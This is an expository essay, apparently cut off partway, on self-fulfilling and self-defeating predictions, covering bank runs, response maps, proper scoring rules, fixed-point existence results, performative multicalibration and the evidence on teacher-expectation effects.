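# Self-fulfilling predictions and beliefs that change their own truth

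## What does it mean for a belief to change its own truth?

A self-fulfilling prediction helps to bring about the outcome it describes, and a self-defeating prediction helps to prevent it. Most beliefs do neither. Expecting rain, for example, doesn't make it rain. But beliefs about banks, elections, exams, prices and other people often influence the behaviour that determines whether those beliefs come true. In such cases it isn't enough to ask whether a belief matches the facts, because the facts depend partly on the belief. Sociologists, philosophers, economists and computer scientists have all worked on this problem and given it a confusing number of names, including the Oedipus effect, reflexive prediction, reactivity and performativity.

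The best-known name for a belief that makes itself true, "self-fulfilling prophecy", comes from the sociologist Merton (1948). *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* illustrates the idea with an invented bank. One Wednesday in 1932, depositors at the flourishing Last National Bank start withdrawing their money because they believe a rumour that it is insolvent. The lengthening queue alarms other depositors, and by the end of Thursday the bank really is insolvent. In Merton's story, it would have gone on for years without the rumour.

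Merton defined a self-fulfilling prophecy as "a false definition of the situation" that prompts new behaviour, which "makes the originally false conception come true". He thought the initial falsehood made these cases pernicious, because someone whose rumour ruins a bank can then point to the ruin as proof that they were right. He was mainly concerned with racial discrimination. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that Black workers broke strikes. The excluded workers, who had few other jobs open to them, then took work from employers facing strikes. As evidence that exclusion led to strikebreaking, Merton noted that Black strikebreaking virtually disappeared in industries where the unions had begun to admit Black workers.

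### When does a case count?

Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, made that kind of test explicit. A teacher believes a pupil is gifted, so she gives the pupil harder material and more encouragement, and the pupil does well as a result. For the belief to be self-fulfilling, the pupil must actually do well; a teacher who merely sees brilliance in ordinary work is showing confirmation bias. It must also be true that a different belief would have led to a different result. If the pupil would have excelled even if the teacher had thought the pupil mediocre, her belief only reflected existing talent.

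Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened, a condition Merton left implicit. The depositors, for example, think the bank was unsound from the start. British drivers keep left because each expects the others to do so. That expectation sustains itself, but Biggs excludes it because the drivers know why they keep left.

Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the belief be false at first. Suppose police charge an unruly crowd because they think it is violent, and the crowd fights back. There may be no good answer to whether the crowd was "really" peaceable beforehand, but it would have dispersed if the police had held back. Biggs therefore speaks of beliefs that are "false or arbitrary", where a belief is arbitrary if holding a different one would have created a different reality.

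*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction*, a philosophical article on forecasts that people or machines use in making decisions, does not require a self-fulfilling prediction to be false at first. Its definition requires only that the outcome come about because of how someone used the prediction. A pupil may succeed because a teacher expected it and set challenging exercises. The prediction caused this success, even though the pupil would otherwise have found some other motivation and succeeded too. Another teacher's high expectations would have led her to mark an essay generously, but the essay is so good that it gets a high mark without her generosity. Her prediction guaranteed the high mark but did not cause it, so the article doesn't count this as self-fulfilment.

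The broader definition is more useful for questions about what one ought to believe or announce, because a forecaster who understands her own influence perfectly still has to choose a forecast. Her problem is, if anything, harder than the mistaken depositor's. Biggs's misunderstanding condition makes sense for a sociologist who wants to explain how errors survive.

Merton's bank works better as a model than as history. Runs forced some sound American banks to suspend withdrawals, but Biggs found little evidence that they often destroyed solvent ones. Studies of the 1930s, including the Chicago panic of 1932 where Merton set his parable, found that the finances of the banks that failed already differed from those of the survivors. Large depositors, who knew more about a bank's position, tended to keep their money in solvent banks.

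### Private beliefs, public forecasts and idle ones

A belief can affect whether it comes true even if no one else knows about it. In Merton's example, a student is so sure he will fail an exam that he worries instead of studying, and then fails. Confidence may similarly make success more likely. In these cases the belief itself is the cause, so the student can't believe one thing and get the effects of believing another.

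The bank rumour works through other people. Its effect depends on what claim reaches the depositors and whether they trust it, and the person who makes the claim may privately believe something else. An economist could think a collapse likely and still publish a reassuring figure. This difference between what a forecaster believes and what she announces allows dishonesty. It also makes what honesty requires harder to define, because her belief about the bank should change with what she decides to publish. An unpublished forecast can have the same kind of effect if someone acts on it, as when a teacher quietly gives harder exercises to the pupils she expects to do well.

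Some forecasts come true without affecting what they predict. Merton's example is Halley's comet, because astronomers' predictions do not change its orbit. Such a forecast can be as accurate as a self-fulfilling one, so nobody could distinguish the two from their accuracy alone.

### From true and false to probabilities

The beliefs so far have been flat assertions, such as "the bank will fail" or "the pupil will succeed." Real forecasts usually come with a degree of confidence, and their effects usually vary in degree too. Philosophers call a degree of belief a *credence* and express it as a probability between 0 and 1.

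Kopec (2011), in *A More Fulfilling (and Frustrating) Take on Reflexive Predictions*, used an imagined election to show why the all-or-nothing picture fails. Smith leads Jones by nine votes, and ten undecided voters will each toss a coin. Jones can win only if all ten coins favour him, a chance of 1 in 1,024. An analyst then predicts on television that Jones will win, and eighteen people who had not meant to vote turn out for him. Jones now leads by nine, and his chance of winning is above 99.9%, but Smith could still win if all ten coins favour him. A definition that demands a guaranteed switch from false to true would therefore exclude this prediction, despite its clear bandwagon effect. Kopec instead counts a prediction as self-fulfilling, at least weakly, if spreading it raises the probability of the event, and as self-frustrating if spreading it lowers that probability.

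Kopec also worked out how this affects the evidence that a successful prediction provides. Suppose three voters each choose between candidates X and Y by tossing a fair coin. An analyst's theory is that voter A will choose X, so she predicts that X will win. If she keeps quiet, X wins with probability 3/4 when her theory is true and 1/4 when it is false, so a win for X favours the theory three to one. If she announces the prediction and voter B decides for X as a result, the probabilities become 1 and 1/2, and a win for X favours her theory only two to one. In another of Kopec's cases, the announcement makes the probability of a correct prediction 3/4 when the theory is true and 1 when it is false, so a correct prediction counts against the theory that produced it. Merton's rumour-monger crudely ignores the effect of his own announcement when he points to the ruined bank as evidence that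 he was right.

For each probability p that someone might believe or announce, f(p) is the resulting chance of the event. The function f is the *response map*. It comes in three basic shapes, which are easiest to picture on a graph with p along the bottom and f(p) up the side.

The comet's map is flat, because the chance of its return is the same whatever anyone says. Self-fulfilling beliefs have rising maps. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the anxious student passes with probability 0.2 + 0.6p, where p is his own credence that he will pass. If he is certain he will fail, he has a 20% chance of passing, and if he is certain he will pass, he has an 80% chance. Self-defeating beliefs have falling maps. The traditional example is a wheat forecast, which *Self-defeating and self-fulfilling reactivity* (Harel, 2026) takes from the earlier philosophical literature. An economist predicts a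 glut and a fall in price, farmers believe him and plant something else, and there is no glut. Again with invented numbers, the chance of a glut might be 0.8 − 0.6p, where p is now the forecast probability of a glut, so raising p from 0 to 1 cuts the chance from 80% to 20%.

Publishing a prediction can affect the outcome even when the response map is flat. Harel imagines a scientist who predicts how many newspaper reports about scientific articles will appear. Editors find the topic fashionable and cover the prediction, without believing or even understanding it, and their coverage brings the total up to the predicted number. The map is flat because a different number would presumably have drawn the same coverage. Harel excludes such cases because nobody reacted to the content of the prediction. The response map fits this distinction, since it shows only how the predicted number affects the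 outcome.

A belief is *self-consistent* if f(p) = p, which means that it is accurate once you count its own effect. Mathematicians call such a p a fixed point, and it is where the graph of f meets the diagonal. The student has one at 50%, since 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5, and so does the wheat economist, since 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.5. A belief can be self-consistent without being self-fulfilling, or the reverse. An accurate forecast of the comet is self-consistent but has no effect on the comet. The student who is certain of success raises his chances to 80%, but is still overconfident by 20 points.

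### Scoring a probability

A single event either happens or doesn't, so it can't show whether a forecast of 70% was right, and forecasters need a way to score probabilities. A common choice is the *Brier loss*, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025, *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*). A forecaster who says 70% loses 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a lower loss is better.

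Squaring the error gives a forecaster a reason to report her real credence. Suppose her credence is 70% and she reports r. Her expected loss is 0.7(1 − r)² + 0.3r², which rearranges to (r − 0.7)² + 0.21. Only the first term depends on r, and it is zero when r is 0.7. Exaggerating to 90% would raise her expected loss from 0.21 to 0.25. If the loss were simply the distance between r and y, her expected loss would be 0.42 if she reported 70% and only 0.30 if she reported 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. A score is a *proper scoring rule* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's real credence. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) calls it strictly proper if every other report does worse. These calculations hold the 0.7 fixed as r varies. If her report also changed the chance of the event, the 0.21 would change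 too, and reporting her real credence would no longer be guaranteed to minimize her expected loss.

*Calibration* is a property of a long record of forecasts. A forecaster is calibrated if about 70% of the events to which she gave 70% happened, and likewise for her other numbers. In a town where it rains on half of all days, someone who says 50% every morning is perfectly calibrated but useless, with an average Brier loss of 0.25. If a colleague says 90% on half the mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains at those rates, she is equally calibrated but has an average loss of only 0.09. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) distinguishes the two qualities, calling calibration "reliability" and the ability to tell cases apart "resolution".

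### A bank with three correct forecasts

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give Merton's bank a response map. A newspaper's AI system publishes the probability p that a certain bank will suffer a run, and readers use the figure in deciding whether to withdraw their money. The chance of a run is then

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

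The product of three brackets is the gap between what the newspaper announces and what happens. It is zero when p is 10%, 60% or 90%, so those are the self-consistent forecasts. In between, the results look like this:

| Announced chance of a run | Resulting chance of a run |
|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 30% | 24.6% |
| 50% | 47.6% |
| 60% | 60% |
| 80% | 82.1% |
| 90% | 90% |
| 100% | 94.6% |

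The map rises over almost its whole range, as expected of a rumour. When the newspaper announces a probability between 10% and 60%, the run is less likely than announced, and when it announces one between 60% and 90%, the run is more likely.

Oesterheld and colleagues treat the fixed points as a standard of honesty because if f(p) could be far from p, readers would learn little about the real danger from the published figure.

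A small error shrinks over repeated corrections near the lowest and highest fixed points, but grows near the middle one. Suppose the newspaper announces a 20% chance of a run, calculates that the chance is now 15.8%, publishes that as a correction, and keeps repeating the process, with readers always reacting to the latest figure. The announced figures are 20%, 15.8%, 12.9%, 11.3% and 10.6%, approaching 10%. If the newspaper starts at 58%, two points below the middle fixed point, the figures are 58%, 57.5%, 57.0% and 56.3%, and they keep falling, slowly at first, until they approach 10%. Any start above 60% ends up near 90%.

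The slope of the map explains this. Near a fixed point, an error in the announcement produces an error in the resulting chance roughly equal to the original error times the slope there. The slope of f is 0.4 at 10% and 0.64 at 90%, so each round of correction shrinks a small error to about two fifths or two thirds of its size. At 60% the slope is 1.225, so each round makes the error more than a fifth larger. A newspaper that repeatedly corrects its announcement will therefore never settle on 60% unless it starts exactly there.

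This makes 60% fragile but not inaccurate, since a newspaper that knows the map can publish 60% and be right. If it published 61% instead, it would miss by only about 0.2 points, while publishing 11% instead of 10% would miss by about 0.6.

Suppose there are a hundred such banks in separate towns. If every local newspaper announces a 10% chance of a run, about ten banks suffer runs. If every newspaper announces 60%, about sixty do, and if every newspaper announces 90%, about ninety do. All three forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so the requirement that a forecast be correct doesn't determine which one a newspaper should print.

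## Can a correct forecast exist when people react to it?

The newspaper's response map had three correct forecasts, but nothing so far guarantees that a map has even one. In 1928, when many economists hoped to forecast the economy with new statistical methods, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that public forecasts of the economy could not be correct. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he reasoned that any forecast published with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that changed the outcome, and so would invalidate itself. He thought this problem affected predictions about society in general, but not predictions about nature.

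The obvious remedy is to allow for people's reaction in advance. Morgenstern thought this reasoning never ended, and he illustrated it with Sherlock Holmes fleeing from Moriarty. If Holmes takes the train to Dover, Moriarty will be waiting there, so Holmes should get off at an earlier station. But Moriarty can work that out too, so Holmes should go to Dover after all, and so on. An economist who corrects her forecast for the public's reaction seems to be in the same position, because the public will also react to the corrected forecast.

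### Prices and polls

There could be a forecast that needs no correction even if a series of corrections may never end. Two papers made this point in 1954. *The Predictability of Social Events*, by Grunberg and Modigliani, is about prices, and Herbert Simon's paper is about elections.

Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which may. Suppose, with invented numbers, that wheat farmers plant more when they expect a higher price, and that if they expect a price of P, the price at harvest is 12 − 0.5P. Without a forecast they expect 10, so the harvest price will be 7. An economist who works this out has a correct private prediction. But if she publishes 7 and the farmers believe her, they plant less and the price is 8.5. If she publishes 8.5 instead, the price is 7.75. Both forecasts fail because the farmers react to them,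 as Morgenstern feared. But if she publishes 8, the farmers plant for that price and the harvest price is 8, so her forecast is correct.

Simon asked the same question about polls, which can affect votes in two opposite ways. *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* defines a bandwagon effect as a shift towards the leading party and an underdog effect as a shift towards one that is trailing. Suppose an accurate survey finds that 52% of voters support the mayor, and that she gains 0.4 points for each point the published figure is above 50%. If the pollster publishes 52%, the mayor gets 52.8%. A forecast of about 53.3% would be correct. With an underdog effect of the same size, publishing 52% gives the mayor 51.2%, and the correct forecast is about 51.4%. In both cases the pollster can publish a correct forecast, but it differs from the survey result.

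### Why the graph must cross the diagonal

These examples use straight lines, but the result is much more general. Let f be any continuous response map from [0,1] to [0,1]. Continuous means that the graph has no jumps, so a small enough change in p makes as small a change in f(p) as you like. Define the gap between outcome and announcement as

g(p) = f(p) − p.

At p = 0, the gap g(p) = f(p) − p equals f(0), which can't be negative because a probability can't be below 0. At p = 1, it equals f(1) − 1, which can't be positive because a probability can't be above 1. Since f is continuous, g is too. By the intermediate value theorem, a continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero at some point, so g(p) = 0 for some p from 0 to 1. At any such point f(p) = p, which makes p a self-consistent forecast.

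Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the proof as a drawing exercise. If you join a point on the left edge of a square to a point on the right edge without lifting the pencil or leaving the square, your line must touch the diagonal. The proof holds however strongly people react, and whether they follow the forecast or defy it. It also works for prices and vote shares, as long as they stay within fixed limits.

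However, forecasters often publish several numbers at once. Suppose a central bank forecasts inflation and unemployment, and each outcome depends on both forecasts. Correcting either forecast then changes both outcomes. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which both 1954 papers used, covers this case. It says that any continuous map from a closed, bounded, convex set into itself leaves at least one point where it is. A set is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The rectangle of all inflation and unemployment figures within given limits is convex, and so is the triangle of all ways to divide probability among three candidates. Convexity matters because rotating a ring, which is not convex, moves every point, whereas rotating a disc leaves its centre in place. If inflation and unemployment vary continuously with the bank's forecasts and stay within the given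 limits, at least one pair of forecasts will therefore match the outcomes it produces.

### What the proof leaves out

Grunberg and Modigliani's proof shows that a correct forecast exists, but it gives no help in finding one. They were therefore too optimistic in concluding that the main difficulties of social prediction "turn out to be those of private predictions."

Someone who knows a one-dimensional map can find a fixed point by repeated halving. If announcing 50% would lead to a chance below 50%, there must be a fixed point between 0 and 50%, so she checks 25% next. Ten such checks locate it to within about a tenth of a point. This requires knowing what would happen after each announcement, which a pollster can't find out by rerunning the same election.

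Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, stresses that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know every equation in the model, including the one for how far suppliers believe her. Suppose the wheat farmers only half trust the economist, so they expect a price halfway between her forecast and their own of 10. If she publishes 8, they expect 9, and the harvest price is 7.5. The correct public forecast is now 7.6. It depends on how much the farmers trust the economist, which she may never discover.

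Palacio-Vera's own model, in which people revise their expectations after being wrong, makes this less of a problem in some settings. He calls people "hermits" if they do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be jammed. With enough hermits, a correct public forecast is possible whenever a correct private one is, even if the forecaster doesn't know how much people believe her. "Trackers" do what they expect others to do, like depositors who join a bank run. When nearly everyone is a tracker, the main obstacle is the forecaster's credibility.

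In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) found that in a model of a whole economy trading under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

### When the response jumps

One objection to Simon's proof is that votes come in whole numbers, so vote shares can't vary continuously. This matters little if a million voters each change their minds at a slightly different published figure. Each jump in the graph is then only one vote high, and some forecast will be correct to within about a vote. The objection is more serious when many people react at the same figure, or when an institution uses a cut-off. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) points out that school counsellors often give extra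 attention to students whose predicted probabilities fall below a fixed threshold.

Suppose a school gives a tutor to every pupil whose announced chance of failing is at least 50%. Without a tutor 90% of these pupils fail, and with one only 10% do. The response map is

f(p) = 0.9 if p is below 0.5, and f(p) = 0.1 otherwise.

A correct forecast would have to be 90% or 10%, because no other chances are possible. But if the school announces 90%, the pupil gets a tutor and the chance falls to 10%. If it announces 10%, the pupil gets no tutor and the chance is 90%. So there is no correct forecast, and the closest the school can get is exactly 50%, which is 40 points too high.

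Only a downward jump can cause this problem, because the graph has to get from above the diagonal to below it, and an upward jump can't take it across. A rising map, the kind that goes with self-fulfilling beliefs, can only jump upward, so it always has a self-consistent forecast.

Increasing tutoring gradually would restore a fixed point, a forecast that stays correct after it is announced, but it wouldn't help much. Suppose that as the announced chance of failing rose from 49% to 51%, the school added tutoring so that the actual chance fell in a straight line from 90% to 10%. Announcing 50% would be correct, but the line is so steep that announcing 50.1% would lead to an actual chance of 46%.

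### Machines that falsify predictions

In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael (2019) discusses machines designed to react like this. Such a machine could be a box with a red light and a green light that takes a prediction of which light it will flash, then flashes the other one. A few lines of computer code would do the same job.

This seems puzzling given a claim the mathematician Laplace made in 1814. In a deterministic universe, the laws of nature and the complete state of things at one time fix everything that happens later, so an intelligence that knew both should be able to predict what the box will do. But if the intelligence has to show the box its prediction, the prediction will always be wrong.

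Ismael's solution has two parts. First, determinism doesn't imply that anything inside the universe could know the universe's complete state. However many facts a predictor collects, it can't rule out that something else will affect the result. Second, the prediction is itself one of the causes of what the box does. The predictor has to know what it will predict before it can work out which light will flash, but once it knows which light will flash, it has to change its prediction, so more computing power wouldn't help. An onlooker who sees the prediction go in can easily say which light will flash, and so can a predictor that keeps its answer hidden. A correct prediction is therefore possible in private but not in public, a combination that Grunberg and Modigliani ruled out for continuous responses.

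Their proof doesn't apply because the box accepts only two predictions, with nothing in between. Whether letting it accept probabilities would help depends on its design. If the box flashes green with probability 1 − p when told that the chance of green is p, then a forecast of 50% is correct. If it flashes green whenever p is below 50% and red otherwise, every forecast misses by at least 50 points. This second rule is a more extreme version of the tutor map.

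Ismael also connects the box to puzzles about self-reference. A machine can't correctly answer the question "Is the answer you are about to display 'no'?" The box has the same problem, except that its prediction fails through a causal process that takes time. Philosophers have found similar problems with credences that refer to themselves.

### Forecasting without knowing the map

A forecaster who gets many attempts can learn from her errors, so she needn't know in advance how people will react to her forecasts. In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster who randomizes can become calibrated, to any desired precision, on any sequence of events, even if an opponent who knows her method chooses the outcomes. One way is to find two neighbouring forecasts, one of which has been too low in the past and the other too high. She chooses between them at random, with the odds set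 so that her errors tend to cancel out, whatever happens next.

But the opponent has to fix each outcome before seeing which number the forecaster draws, whereas the school in the tutor example sees the number first. Of the pupils given a forecast of 49.9%, 90% will fail, and of those given 50.1%, 10% will, so randomizing between the two numbers can't make either one correct.

Perdomo gets around this by changing what counts as a valid forecast. In his setting each person has some features x, such as past grades, and receives a forecast p. The outcome y then depends on both x and p. The forecaster has to pass a collection of tests, each of which is a function c(x,p) that gives a weight to every combination of features and forecast. She passes if, for every test in the collection,

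|E[c(x,p)(y − p)]| ≤ ε,

where E stands for the average over people and ε is a small tolerance. If c is 1 for everyone, the condition is that the average forecast matches the average outcome. If c is 1 for girls and 0 for boys, they must match among girls. If c is 1 only when the forecast is 70%, the condition is ordinary calibration for forecasts of 70%. Perdomo calls a predictor that passes *performatively multicalibrated*. "Multi" refers to the many tests, and "performatively" to the fact that the outcomes are the ones that its own forecasts helped to produce. With every possible test in the collection, each forecast would have to equal the true chance that results from it, and the tutor map makes that impossible. A smaller collection demands less.

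To find such a predictor, Perdomo starts with a problem that looks harder. In each round, the forecaster commits to a rule for turning features into forecasts, and then an opponent who knows the forecast chooses the person and the outcome. Several existing algorithms keep the total weighted error small compared with the number of rounds, whatever the opponent does. Because this holds for any opponent, it also holds when the public reacts to forecasts.

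Perdomo uses one called K29, which Vladimir Vovk and colleagues published in 2005. For each possible forecast p, the forecaster computes a total S(p) of her past errors, y minus the forecast, with weights that depend on how the earlier features and forecasts compare with the present features and p. Typically, a positive total means that forecasts like p have been too low for people like this one, and a negative total means that they have been too high. If S(1) is positive or zero, she announces 100%. Otherwise, if S(0) is negative or zero, she announces 0%. In the remaining case, S starts above zero and ends below it, so she announces a number at which it crosses zero. Her next error then can't reinforce her accumulated errors, and over T rounds the total grows only about as fast as √T.

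This is the crossing argument from 1954 again, but she now applies it to her own record of errors, which varies smoothly with p because she chose smooth weights. The public's response can jump, because Perdomo assumes only that outcomes stay within fixed limits. Most earlier work on training models whose forecasts affect their data had assumed that small changes in a model have small effects, which excludes schools with cut-offs.

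After n rounds she has n rules. Her final predictor picks one of them at random each time it makes a forecast. People react to the number they receive, whichever rule it came from, so the average error of this mixture is the average of the errors of the n rules. Her record already provides an estimate of that average. Perdomo proves that, except with probability δ, the error on every test is at most

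(total online error)/n + 4√((log |C| + log(1/δ))/n),

where |C| is the number of tests and each test's weights lie between −1 and 1. The total online error here is a bound that grows like √n, so both terms shrink in proportion to 1/√n. Halving the guaranteed error takes four times as much data. For ten tests and 95% confidence, the bound comes to about 0.12 after 10,000 rounds and 0.012 after a million. The actual error may well be smaller, but 12 points is not much of a guarantee for a school with 10,000 pupils' records.

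### How the forecaster gets past a jump

The tutor map still has no self-consistent forecast, so the forecaster can pass the tests only if they fail to detect some of her errors. She could announce 49.9% to a random half of the pupils and 50.1% to the rest. Overall, 50% would fail, which equals the average forecast. Any test whose weights change smoothly with p gives nearly the same weight to 49.9% and 50.1%, so the two large errors almost cancel. With c(x,p) = p, for example, the average weighted error is about −0.0004.

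A test that gives weight 1 to pupils with tutors and 0 to the rest would reveal the problem, with an average error of about −0.2. But its weight jumps at 50%, and Perdomo's guarantee for K29 covers only tests that are continuous in the forecast. This limitation is serious here because the school treats 49.9% and 50.1% very differently. A pupil who gets the lower number has a 90% chance of failing, and anyone who knows the cut-off can work that out.

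The mixture also effectively assigns tutors by lottery. If the school announced 50% to all the pupils, they would all get tutors and only 10% would fail. That forecast would be 40 percentage points too high, but the pupils would be much better off.

The method also requires the forecaster to deploy one rule after another and observe the results, each time with new people who come from the same population and react to forecasts in the same way, so it doesn't help a pollster with a single election to forecast. It also assumes that her forecasts can change the outcomes but not the features.

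### Calibrated but worthless

Perdomo also finds that a forecast can pass demanding tests and still be as inaccurate as possible. In the simplest example, the chance of an outcome always equals the announced probability, so f(p) = p. Ismael describes a yes-or-no version in which someone asks a machine what answer it is about to display, and whatever it displays will be right.

A forecaster who always announces 50% for such an outcome is perfectly calibrated but has an average Brier loss of 0.25, like the person who said 50% every morning in the rainy town. Unlike that person, she creates the uncertainty through her own forecast. If she always announced 0%, the outcome would never happen, and if she always announced 100%, it would always happen, so her loss would be zero either way. In general, the expected loss from announcing a probability p is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50%.

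In that example 0% and 100% are calibrated too, so she could switch to either and stay calibrated. But no single forecast is self-consistent in Perdomo's own example, where the chance of the outcome is p + 0.01 if the announced p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher. Alternating between 50% and a number just above it passes every continuous test to any desired precision, but its loss is about 0.25, the highest of any forecast in this example. Always announcing 0% has a loss of only 0.01, but it fails a sufficiently strict test because the outcome then happens 1% of the time.

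## How far does confidence, or another person's expectation, make itself true?

The anxious student's map, which made his chance of passing 0.2 + 0.6p, was invented. The steepness of real maps matters because two different beliefs can both be self-consistent only if the chance of success rises between them by exactly as much as the belief does. For example, if a student would be right to expect a 40% chance of passing and would also be right to expect 70%, then raising his confidence from 40% to 70% must raise his chance of passing by 30 percentage points.

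Expectations can affect success in two ways. Someone who expects to succeed may try harder, persist longer or worry less. A teacher or manager who expects someone to succeed may also treat her better, even if she never learns of the expectation. The two effects can combine, as when a teacher's encouragement makes a pupil more confident.

### Why a correlation isn't enough

Confident people succeed more often. In a 2003 meta-analysis of 48 studies, Tim Woodman and Lew Hardy found an average correlation of 0.24 between athletes' self-confidence and their performance. (Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) But good athletes have reason to be confident, so a correlation like this would exist even if confidence had no effect on performance.

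Suppose half the pupils in a class have an 80% chance of passing an exam and the other half have a 30% chance. Their confidence has no effect on these chances, but each pupil knows his own. Confidence would then predict success well, because the pupils with better chances would be more confident. The correlation wouldn't show what would happen to any one pupil if his confidence changed.

Teachers' expectations raise the same problem. If a teacher expects a pupil to do badly and the pupil does, her expectation may have caused the failure, or she may have based it on the pupil's earlier work. Rosenthal and Jacobson (1968), in *Teacher Expectations for the Disadvantaged*, argued that an experimenter can separate these explanations only by creating expectations that have nothing to do with past behaviour.

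Rosenthal had already done this with rats. He gave twelve psychology students five rats each, all of the same strain, and told half the students that their rats had been bred to be good at mazes. The supposedly bright rats learned the maze better. Their students also reported handling them more, and more gently. The rats couldn't know how they had been labelled, so any effect of the labels on the rats must have come through the students' behaviour.

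*Social Perception and Interpersonal Behavior* (Snyder, Tanke and Berscheid, 1977) reports a well-known experiment with people. Men talked by telephone to women they had never met, after seeing a photograph that supposedly showed the woman on the line. The experimenters had chosen an attractive or an unattractive photograph at random, and the women didn't know about it. Judges who heard only the women's half of the conversation rated the women as friendlier and more sociable when the man had seen an attractive photograph. Since the judges hadn't seen the photographs, the men's expectations must have changed how the women behaved, presumably because the men were warmer to them. But the conversations were short and each man had little besides the photograph to go on, whereas a teacher soon knows much more about a pupil.

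### The Oak School experiment

Rosenthal and Jacobson tried the same approach at an elementary school in the San Francisco area, which they called Oak School. In May 1964 the teachers gave their pupils a standard intelligence test with a false cover, which they believed could predict which children were about to make unusual progress. In September the researchers casually told each teacher which children in her new class the test had supposedly identified. The researchers had chosen these children, about five per class or a fifth of the pupils, using a table of random numbers.

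By the end of the school year, the named children had gained more IQ points on average than their classmates, with the largest difference in the first and second grades. The teachers didn't seem to have spent more time with the named children, so Rosenthal and Jacobson suspected that tone of voice, facial expression and posture had conveyed the teachers' expectations. Teachers also described the named children as happier and more curious. Among the children who had not been named, those whose IQs rose most got the least favourable ratings.

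The data behind the most striking result are poor. A table in Wineburg (1987) lists only 23 named children across the six first- and second-grade classes. In one of these classes, the 19 other children had an average reasoning IQ of 31 at the start. If that score were accurate, nearly the whole class would have been severely disabled, so the test more likely didn't work for them. Random selection makes such errors as likely to favour one group as the other, but in a group of only 23 children, a few strange scores can produce a large difference. Jussim (2012), in *The Once Raging and Still Smoldering Pygmalion Controversy*, says that the entire effect depended on outliers and on IQ scores outside the test's proper range. He adds that the two sides disagree less than their tone suggests, since critics put the effect on IQ at zero, while the results that supporters rely on are often zero too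 and never consistently much above a correlation of 0.2.

### What later classroom studies found

Rosenthal soon repeated the experiment at another school and found no effect, as Hill and Jones (2021) recount in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies in the Classroom*. Jussim and Harber (2005) reviewed 35 years of research in *Teacher Expectations and Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* and reported that slightly more than a third of the replications had found a statistically significant effect. A powerful effect should have appeared in more of them, but if there were no effect, only about one in twenty should have found one by chance. Jussim and Harber concluded that the effect is real but usually small, with a correlation of about 0.1 to 0.2, and that it is more likely to fade over the years than to build up.

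Even this estimate may be too high. *Teacher Expectations*, another chapter of Jussim's book, collects studies that followed ordinary classrooms without giving teachers false information. The average effect is 0.17 if every study counts equally, but only 0.07 if larger studies count for more. Jussim's explanation is that journals rarely publish results near zero, and a small study has to find a large effect to reach statistical significance. The small studies that get published therefore tend to overestimate the effect.

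Experiments may also underestimate the effect. They can measure what a belief does only if the teachers come to hold it, and a teacher who has taught a child for months may ignore a stranger's list. Raudenbush (1984), in *Magnitude of Teacher Expectancy Effects on Pupil IQ*, called this step the Achilles' heel of such experiments. His synthesis of 18 of them found an average effect of only 0.11 standard deviations, with larger effects where teachers had barely met the pupils before getting the false information. Biggs adds that once newspapers had reported the Oak School result, teachers had reason to be suspicious of psychologists with lists of gifted children. He therefore treats experimental results as a lower limit on what belief can do.

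Hill and Jones avoided the problem by using beliefs that teachers already held. North Carolina asked teachers to rate every pupil's mastery on a four-level scale, just after the pupils took a state test but before the teachers saw the scores. The researchers used each teacher's ratings from other years to estimate how much she generally over- or underrated pupils. They then looked at how the same pupil's scores changed as he moved between more and less optimistic teachers. The tests were multiple choice and the teachers didn't mark them, so generous marking couldn't explain the result.

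A rating one level higher raised a pupil's score by about 0.07 standard deviations. For a pupil with an even chance of scoring above the state average, that would raise the chance to about 53%. If the effects of each step add up, going from the lowest level to the highest would raise it to about 58%. Hill and Jones checked whether the optimism of a teacher the pupil hadn't yet had predicted his present scores, and it didn't. The method still assumes that optimistic teachers aren't also better in other ways, and that is hard to verify completely. The gains generally didn't last into later years, although they grew when a pupil had the same teacher twice.

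Some people may be much more sensitive to expectations than these averages suggest. Jussim and Harber thought that powerful effects might occur among pupils from stigmatized groups, though there is less evidence for this, and it is unclear whether such effects help pupils more often than they harm them. Hill and Jones also describe a 2017 study by Glover, Pallais and Pariente in which grocery-store workers were assigned to managers almost at random. Workers from ethnic minorities put in less effort under managers biased against minorities, which would tend to confirm the managers' low opinion of them.

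Expectations have effects on results that are too small to explain most of the link between the two. Jussim (2015), in *Précis of Social Perception and Social Reality*, attributes most of that link to accuracy, meaning that teachers usually expect success from pupils who were going to succeed anyway.

### How much does optimism help on a test?

In *(Too) Optimistic About Optimism*, Tenney, Logg and Moore (2015) changed people's expectations about themselves and compared the results with other people's predictions. In one experiment, 102 people took a short practice test in which they guessed strangers' ages from photographs. The researchers then randomly told each person that they would probably get either 70% or 30% of the real test right.

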